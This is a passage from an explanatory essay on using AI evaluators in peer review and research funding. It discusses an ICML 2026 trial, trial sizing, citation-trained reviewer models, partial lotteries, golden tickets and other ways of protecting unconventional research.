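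With several committees and several evaluators, the same design could measure how often they reject the same papers. Suppose three evaluators each accept 30% of a pool. If their decisions are independent, all three reject 0.7³, or about 34%, of the papers. If they always agree, they all reject 70%. The figures for three human committees and three AI evaluators would each fall between these. If the AI figure was higher than the human one mainly for novel papers, a novel paper rejected by one AI evaluator would have less chance of being accepted by another.

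Re-deciding an old pool can't show how authors would respond to an AI evaluator, because they wrote those papers for human reviewers.

### The ICML 2026 trial

A randomised trial during a real conference captures how people behave, and the ICML 2026 trial is the largest relevant one so far. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which compared a ban on language models with a permissive policy that let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

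Authors could insist on the ban, which they did for 29% of main-track papers. The organisers also placed a random 10% (1,686) of the remaining 16,877 papers under the ban. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy.

The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others. The two groups' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. The area chairs, who oversee reviewing, rated the longer reviews written under the permissive policy very slightly higher.

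A second part of the trial randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. Kim and colleagues could then compare reviews of the same paper for 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. The average difference in score was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.07.

These results reflect the policies more than the use of AI, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. An AI-text detector classed 48% of the reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those from the others.

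So the ban changed the writing of perhaps one reviewer in eight. If it did not affect the rest, an average difference of 0.07 points would mean a difference of about half a point among those whose writing changed. The survey implies a larger change in behaviour, with 91.5% using a language model under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the ban. On those figures, the largest effect would be only about 0.1 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their trial measures the effect of assigning a policy, not of any particular use of AI.

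More importantly for unconventional research, neither policy allowed a model to judge papers, and people made every decision in both groups. The trial was also too small to test the most novel tenth of papers separately, because only about 170 of them would have been moved to the ban. With so few papers, a fall in acceptance from 25% to 20% under the permissive policy would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time.

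### How large a trial would need to be

In a direct test, conference organisers would randomly assign submissions either to human reviewers alone or to a process in which an AI evaluator's score counts towards the decision. They would calculate each paper's novelty from its reference list on the day it arrived, so that the outcome couldn't influence which papers they called novel. They would also accept the same share of papers from each group, because otherwise a lenient evaluator could increase the number accepted from its own group.

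Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 25% to 20% among the most novel tenth of papers. The number of such papers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

That makes 2,180 novel papers in all. Since they are a tenth of submissions, the trial needs about 22,000 submissions.

ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions, so one very large conference would be just big enough if every author took part. But only 16,877 papers were available for the ICML trial, and authors might be less willing to let an AI evaluator affect the decision than to let reviewers polish their prose. With 16,877 submissions split evenly, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 70%. Detecting a smaller fall, from 25% to 22.5%, would require roughly 4,500 novel papers in each group, or about 91,000 submissions, so several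 conferences would have to run the same trial and combine their results.

A clear fall among novel papers, with no similar fall among the others, would support the worry. A precise result near zero would be evidence against it for that evaluator and conference. An imprecise result near zero, like the one the ICML trial could give for novel papers, shouldn't be treated as strong evidence either way.

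Randomly assigning papers within one conference can't test the effects of using an evaluator widely. A rejected author can still go to another venue with human reviewers, and authors won't change their research for an evaluator that may never review their work. Organisers could instead randomly assign whole subject areas, so that all the main venues in some areas used the evaluator for several years while those in other areas didn't. The outcomes would include the spread of topics and how many rejected papers were published elsewhere. Another possible outcome is how often two reviewers raise the same problem, which *Twice-Told Critiques* measures. There might be only twenty or thirty suitable areas, though, and the popularity of topics changes quickly in all of them, so such a trial could detect only large effects.

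### Finding out what happened to rejected work

All of these tests except matched edits would be more informative with good records of rejected work. Researchers now usually trace a rejected paper by searching for a later one with a similar title and abstract. *ReviewGuard* found that 94% of a checked sample of its matches were correct, but this doesn't show how many papers the search missed because the authors had changed the title or split the work in two.

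Conferences and funders could instead ask authors at submission for permission to contact them after one, five and ten years. They would report whether they had published the work, changed it or given it up, and why. Funders would benefit most, because an abandoned proposal usually leaves no public trace. Some authors wouldn't reply, and those whose projects had failed might be the least likely to, so conferences and funders should make extra efforts to reach a random sample of those who don't respond.

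But follow-up can't show what a rejected proposal would have achieved with the money. To learn that, a funder has to pay for some proposals it would normally turn down. Similarly, lenders sometimes approve a few applicants who fall below their scoring model's cutoff, to see how many repay.

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and can pay for 200. It funds the 180 that the AI evaluator scores highest and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 820. The scientists and the people who later judge the results shouldn't know which grants came from the draw. If the randomly chosen projects did nearly as well as those just above the cutoff, the evaluator's ranking would be of little use in that range. If the randomly chosen novel projects did better than conventional projects with similar scores, the evaluator would be undervaluing novelty.

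Twenty random grants wouldn't be enough to estimate the success rate precisely. If three of them succeeded, the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. After ten such rounds, with 30 successes in 200 grants, the range would narrow to roughly 10% to 21%. A funder mainly interested in unconventional work could learn faster by drawing more of the random grants from novel proposals with low scores.

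A journal could run the same experiment at much lower cost. It would publish a random sample of the papers that its reviewers considered sound but its evaluator ranked too low, without marking them. These papers would have the journal's name and readership, so their citations would be a fairer measure of what the evaluator had missed than the citations of rejected papers that appeared in less visible places.

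## Training targets and decision rules that leave room for unconventional work

Journals and funders can make room for unconventional work before anyone has run these tests. Developers can change what an evaluator learns to predict, and editors and funders can change how they use its scores to make decisions. Any change that accepts more long shots will also accept more work that fails, so the drawbacks of each remedy matter as much as its potential benefits.

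### Training on later outcomes

*ReviewGuard* combines review scores with later citations. Its developers first fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen2-7B, on the reviews and ratings of 16,861 machine learning submissions. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,567 accepted papers to bring the model's ratings closer to later citations. For a paper with c citations, a rating r between 1 and 10 earns

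R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)| + bonus

The bonus is 4 if c is above 150 and r is at least 7, and otherwise 0. Rewards below 1 count as 1, and rewards above 14 count as 14. For example, a paper with 20 citations has a target rating of 4, and a model that rates it 6 receives a reward of 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. Every paper with 50 or more citations has a target of 10.

The model's developers traced 2,365 rejected papers to later publications and used none of these papers in training. Across them, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations. For the 1,000 most cited, the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the original human ratings.

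The second comparison makes the model look better than it should. Among the top 1,000 papers, average citations range from 214 in the most cited tenth to about 6 in the least cited tenth. The other 1,365 papers had at most about 6 citations each, and whether such a paper gets two citations or four is largely luck. Leaving them out removes the comparisons that are hardest to predict. An editor can't leave them out, because nobody knows at submission which papers will get few citations, so 0.612 is the more relevant figure.

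The human ratings are also at a disadvantage. Conferences had rejected all of these papers, usually because of low ratings, so the remaining human ratings fall in a narrow range, which lowers their correlation with any other measure. The model's ratings were not filtered in this way.

Citation training doesn't appear to have been the main source of the improvement. After the first stage, when the model had learned only from reviews, its correlation on the top 1,000 was already 0.681, so learning to imitate reviewers accounts for about two thirds of its lead over them. Averaging out individual reviewers' noise could explain this, though the model may also have seen some of the papers before.

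Of the 2,365 papers, 211 had at least 29 citations. Human reviewers rated 1.4% of these 211 papers 7 or higher. The final model rated 9.5% (20 papers) that high, so it overlooked fewer than the reviewers did but still missed 191.

A smaller test shows how many false alarms an editor might get. Of 91 other rejected papers, 20 reached 29 citations. The model's nine highest-rated papers included three of those 20, and the nine with the best human ratings included one. Nine papers drawn at random would include two on average, so the test is far too small to show that the model helps. The model's other six picks count as false alarms because they had fewer than 29 citations, but they weren't necessarily bad papers.

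The model's best-known successes were also on fairly fashionable topics. It gave 7.7 to MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text. Human reviewers had rated the paper 5.25, and it later received 1,618 citations. The model gave high ratings to 12.1% of the highly cited papers on language but only 7.9% of those on theory.

Part of the reason may be that the reward uses raw citation counts, which aren't adjusted for field or age. A theory paper or a recent paper gets a low target even if it is cited often for its field or age. Adjusting the counts for field and year seems to do little harm to performance. A version trained on adjusted counts predicted them slightly better than the original did (0.641 against 0.623) and flagged almost as many of the papers with the highest adjusted counts.

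### What the reward does to a long shot

Later outcomes can correct a shared prejudice, but they don't by themselves help a project that will probably fail. Take the earlier example of a paper with a 10% chance of 500 citations and otherwise none. A model that knew these odds exactly would expect the following rewards:

| Rating | Reward if it gets 500 citations | Reward if it gets none | Expected reward |
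|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The best rating for the long shot is 1, the lowest available, although its expected citation count is 50. A safe paper that is certain to get 20 citations would get a 4.

The bonus helps somewhat. Under this formula, a rating of 10 becomes the best choice once the chance of success passes about 36%, whereas a model trained on pairwise labels favours the long shot only above 50%. But the training algorithm, the same kind that produced Scientific Judge, rescales the rewards for each paper by how much they vary. If the model's answers for a paper are all either 1 or 10, then after rescaling a 10 gains exactly as much from a success as it loses from a failure, so the size of the bonus no longer matters and the threshold goes back to 50%.

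### Predicting the spread

A single rating can't show that a paper will probably fail but might transform its field. An evaluator could instead give a probability for each range of outcomes, such as fewer than 10 citations, 10 to 150, and more than 150. A developer could train it with the loss that Gong and colleagues used for journal tiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the actual outcome.

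The evaluator gets the lowest average loss by reporting the true odds. The long shot has a 10% chance of a very large success, and the average loss is 0.33 if the evaluator reports 10%, 0.47 if it reports 1%, and 0.69 if it reports 50%. A funder can then rank proposals by their chance of passing 150 citations, which is 10% for the long shot and zero for the safe paper.

A journal with one of those tier models could, without retraining it, rank papers by each paper's predicted probability of being in the top tier instead of by its most likely tier. But publication in a top journal is a poor proxy for a transformative result.

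A funder who follows this rule has to accept that nine in ten of these projects will fail. The bigger danger is that the forecasts are wrong. If the true chance is 3% instead of 10%, the long shot's expected count is 15, and the funder should have chosen the safe paper. Such errors are hard to catch because a correct forecast of 10% could easily produce anywhere from 5 to 16 successes among 100 papers. A developer would need several hundred papers and years of outcomes to check the forecasts closely.

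An evaluator could also predict how much opinions differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context with a model that estimates a range of scores for each option. A funder would then have to decide how to use that range. NIH, the US health research funder, ignores the range of scores and ranks proposals by their average.

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants to rank projects for funding. Each researcher ranked sets of four real, anonymised project abstracts, each shown with 30 invented reviewer scores. Because the scores came from an experimental design and had no connection to the projects' quality, Carson and colleagues could measure how much weight the researchers gave to reviewer disagreement itself.

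The researchers preferred it. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for an increase of 1 in the variance. With 9 as the best score, this amounts to ranking projects by

score = average + 0.1 × variance

A project that every reviewer scores 7 gets 7.0. If half the reviewers score a project 9 and half score it 4, its average is 6.5, but its variance of 6.25 raises its final score to 7.1, putting it ahead of the first project. The closer a project was to a researcher's own field, the more that researcher favoured disagreement. In a second experiment, however, researchers whose budgets shrank tended to drop the projects with the most disagreement, and those whose budgets grew didn't add many back.

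Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of project scores. When money was tight, using the preferences of researchers close to the project's field changed about 10% of funding decisions on average, and using everyone's preferences changed about 5%.

This is good evidence about what scientists want, but it doesn't show that divisive projects turn out better. The follow-up of funded biology applications found no sign that they do. With only three reviewers, much of the disagreement is due to chance, so the formula would partly select projects at random. An evaluator trained on thousands of reviews might do better by learning which kinds of proposal reliably divide reviewers, though the study of Norwegian funders found few such patterns.

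Reviewers also have to judge separately for the spread of their scores to mean much. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025) describes a trial of a system in which reviewers score proposals alone, without meeting as a panel. This keeps a dominant personality from pulling everyone towards one view, but reviewers can't have a colleague explain something they missed.

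### Learning individual tastes

A developer could also stop trying to learn a single taste. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a system that learns one researcher's preferences from 15 comparisons between proposals. It scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. The scores are the same for everybody, but each researcher has different weights:

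preference for A over B = sum of (weight × difference in score) + adjustments from learned rules

Suppose A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, and B scores the reverse. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1 prefers A, because A's weighted total is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2 points higher than B's. Swapping the weights changes the difference to −2, so the researcher prefers B.

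The weights start from a common taste, which the system learns using hindsight. During training, a "teacher" model receives information about how the research turned out and was received. It identifies why the evaluator misjudged a proposal and edits the evaluator's written instructions, which must not reveal the outcome. The finished evaluator uses only information available when the proposal was written.

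Hindsight doesn't necessarily lead an evaluator to score novel work higher. One edit that the system kept reserves the top novelty score for new basic building blocks and gives new combinations of known methods a 2. The standard bibliometric measure of novelty, by contrast, gives unusual combinations high scores.

Fan and colleagues tested the system on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, with ten new comparisons each. They counted a prediction as correct only if it held in both orders, and gave more weight to choices the researcher was confident about. The personalised system scored 0.693, while other ways of personalising a model scored between 0.419 and 0.642. But the common taste alone scored 0.680, a difference of about one comparison out of 70.

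One case is more encouraging than the averages. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five of them. A system that applies one common taste to everyone can't predict both researchers' choices correctly on any of those five, but the personalised system did on three. With personalisation, the number of correct predictions rose from four to eight for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other.

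Fifteen comparisons also didn't remove the system's initial taste. When Fan and colleagues replaced their common taste with a small version of Scientific Judge and repeated the same personal training, the score fell to 0.644. If the starting point undervalues some kind of work, a personalised evaluator may well keep undervaluing it.

Personal evaluators could help a funder that lets several of them each choose a share of the projects it funds. Suppose 70% of a field belongs to one school of thought and 30% to another, and the funder has ten grants. If the majority's evaluators choose seven projects and the minority's choose three, the minority's favourites get funded even though a vote would reject them all. The funder then risks up to three grants on a school that may be wrong.

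Training evaluators on reviews from different research communities seems more promising than buying models from several companies, because those models tend to agree. An evaluator trained on microbiologists' reviews might have rated Barry Marshall's work highly even if one trained on gastroenterologists' reviews had not. Tailored advice also preserved more variety than uniform advice in the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues.

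### Partial lotteries

A funder can keep the same evaluator but give its scores less influence over funding decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that when many people deserve something scarce, choosing strictly by predicted merit is often unfair. Their argument comes from the philosopher John Broome, who thinks that if two patients need one kidney and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%, the second should have some chance of getting it. Predictions are also uncertain, and a fixed ranking repeats the same mistakes about the same people.

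The simplest version is a weighted lottery, in which each proposal's chance is proportional to its score. If three proposals with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 competed for a single grant, their chances would be 50%, 42% and 8%. The third proposal could win despite its low score, so Jain and colleagues also suggest a partial lottery, which randomizes only the less clear cases.

With 1,000 proposals and 250 grants, for example, a funder could fund the top 125 and draw the other 125 from the next 250 on the list. In a simulation of this rule, the expected number of successes fell by only about 2%. When more than two decision-makers used it, the share of applicants rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%. On real data about unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to identify who would stay out of work for at least a year, the loss from the same rule was 0.8%.

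If five venues use the same evaluator and the same fixed cut-off, all five will reject a paper just below it. If each venue instead holds its own random draw that gives the paper a 50% chance, the paper has a 97% chance of being accepted by at least one.

However, a partial lottery doesn't help proposals ranked 376th or lower. It corrects for small errors near the cut-off, but an evaluator that badly misjudges an unconventional proposal will rank it far below the cut-off. The 2% figure also may not apply to research. The simulation counted every success equally, but a few scientific projects are worth far more than all the others, so the loss depends on whether the evaluator can identify those few.

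Funders have begun to award grants by lottery among all the applications that meet a quality threshold. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants this way since 2022. Roughly 60% of applications meet its threshold. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants has risen by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round.

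The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose six points, from 13% to 19%, so the change seems to come from who applied, not from how the Academy chose among them. A lottery may likewise help unconventional research most by attracting proposals from people who would not otherwise apply because they expect a panel to dislike their ideas.

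The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know what research the grants will produce. The published figures also don't show whether the funded projects are more novel. A more varied group of researchers might propose more varied work, but someone would need to test that. The drawbacks are that an outstanding application has no better chance than one that barely passes the threshold, and that an unconventional application still has to pass it.

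### Golden tickets and reserved funds

A golden ticket, or wildcard, lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Reviewers usually get one for each call for proposals. Golden tickets suit work that only a few people admire. If 30% of potential reviewers would love a proposal and the funder picks three at random, there is a 22% chance that at least two of them love it and a 66% chance that at least one does.

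That reviewer may have used the ticket on another proposal, so 66% is an upper limit. The rule also helps weak proposals that a reviewer happens to love. If one reviewer in twenty would wrongly love a bad proposal, the proposal has a 14% chance of getting at least one such reviewer among its three. A funder can limit this harm unusually easily because it sets the number of tickets.

Feliciani (2026) explains in *Wildcard in the review panel* that the timing matters too. Reviewers who must use the ticket before they see the others' opinions can't be swayed by them, but may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. If they wait until the panel has met, they know which proposals need rescuing, but may not dare to back one that everybody else has just criticised.

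Denmark's Villum Foundation combines golden tickets with a reserved fund, a separate budget for risky ideas. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, the scheme exists because panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that look unripe, too risky or even naive at first. Applicants are anonymous to the reviewers, which should help people without a strong record in the field. The foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* describes a panel of 21 international members. Three of them rate each application independently, and every panel member can cast one "decisive vote" for an application, which the foundation then tries to fund.

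The grants are small, at 1 to 2 million Danish kroner for up to two years. The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* reports 298 grants since 2017 and says one round funded 51 projects with 100 million kroner. In a round of that size, 21 decisive votes could settle up to two fifths of the grants.

Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, interviewed scientists who held the scheme's grants. The scientists found the conditions less intrusive than those of ordinary grants, and Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* reports that the scheme generally achieves its aim of promoting risky, novel research. But grant winners are likely to think well of the scheme, and interviews with them can't show what the rejected applicants would have done or what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

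There is even less evidence on golden tickets. Feliciani points out that few projects win only because of a ticket, so it will take many years to collect enough of them to measure the effect. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany uses tickets in some of its calls. The US National Science Foundation has worked on introducing them but had published no results by October 2025.

Golden tickets depend on reviewers disagreeing. If a funder replaced its panel with several copies of one AI evaluator, no copy would give a high score to a proposal the others rejected. A funder that relies on AI scores could still give tickets to a few human reviewers and let them search the rejected proposals. A fund reserved for risky ideas has a similar weakness, because an evaluator that ranks applications by likelihood of success will pick the safest ones.

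### Human review of unfamiliar work

A journal could also send human reviewers the papers that the evaluator is least equipped to judge, but low confidence is an unreliable way to find them. In the Swiss data, Jain and colleagues found that every retrained version of a model made the same confident but wrong prediction about some people. A separate test that compared each person with those in the training data flagged these people as outliers. An evaluator might likewise be sure that a paper is poor because it superficially resembles weak papers, while a check of its methods and references would show that the training data contained nothing much like it.

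Once a journal has found its outliers, it has to decide what to do with them. Jain and colleagues propose pooling the places that would have gone to outliers and allocating them by lottery among all the outliers. In their Swiss example, outliers made up 20% of the people but would have received only about 2% of the places. If there were places for a quarter of all applicants, each outlier would have roughly a 2.5% chance of getting one, a tenth of the average. The lottery is fair among outliers, but as a group they still get only the few places the evaluator would have given them.

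Human review would give unfamiliar papers a better chance, but it takes a lot of work. If a conference with 30,000 submissions flagged 20% of them and sent each flagged paper to three people, it would need 18,000 reviews. Most of the flagged papers would probably be weak, and some would be outliers only because they were badly written or off topic. Since flagging a paper gets it read but doesn't get it accepted, the weak ones would take up reviewers' time more than they would lower the quality of what gets published.

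*ReviewGuard* suggests a method that takes fewer resources for journals that already have human reviews. The editor sees the model's rating beside the average human rating and re-examines the paper when they differ by 1.5 points or more. An editor who wants to protect unconventional work could ask for another review only when the model's rating is higher. This would still miss a paper that both the model and the reviewers rate poorly.

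Jain and colleagues don't think it would be simpler to keep human reviewers and rely on their inconsistency, because prejudice concentrates human errors on the same groups. A deliberate lottery lets a funder choose who gets a second chance and how large that chance is.

### AI as a corrective

Some researchers expect AI reviewers to be more open to new ideas than human reviewers are. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026), in *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, argue that an AI evaluator has no career to protect and can score a paper separately on dimensions such as soundness, originality and long-term potential. A paper with incomplete evidence but a very original idea could get a "high-risk, high-reward" label instead of a rejection. They also suggest training evaluators on papers that reviewers rejected but that later became influential.

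They make this case in an essay and report no experiment to support it. They acknowledge that training mostly on mainstream journals and citations could have the opposite effect, and they want people to make the final decisions.

Separate scores are probably the most practical part of the proposal. Human reviewers can give them too, but an AI evaluator can do so for every paper at little cost. They help only if the originality score is accurate, and the AI systems tested so far judge novelty and significance poorly. The decision rule also has to keep the scores separate, because if an editor accepts the papers with the highest totals, a brilliant but incomplete paper loses to one that is fairly good at everything.

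Training an evaluator on papers that were rejected but later succeeded can introduce survivorship bias. Unless the developer also includes rejected papers that failed, in realistic proportions, the evaluator could learn that strange claims are usually right.

A better argument for optimism is Hedden and Raghavan's point that bias is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many people. A developer can retrain an evaluator that fails a test, which nobody can do with thousands of human reviewers.

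A historical replay would support the optimistic view only if the AI evaluator gave high scores to more of the novel papers that later succeeded than human evaluators did, and to no more of the novel papers that failed. An evaluator that raised its scores for everything unusual would meet the first condition but not the second.
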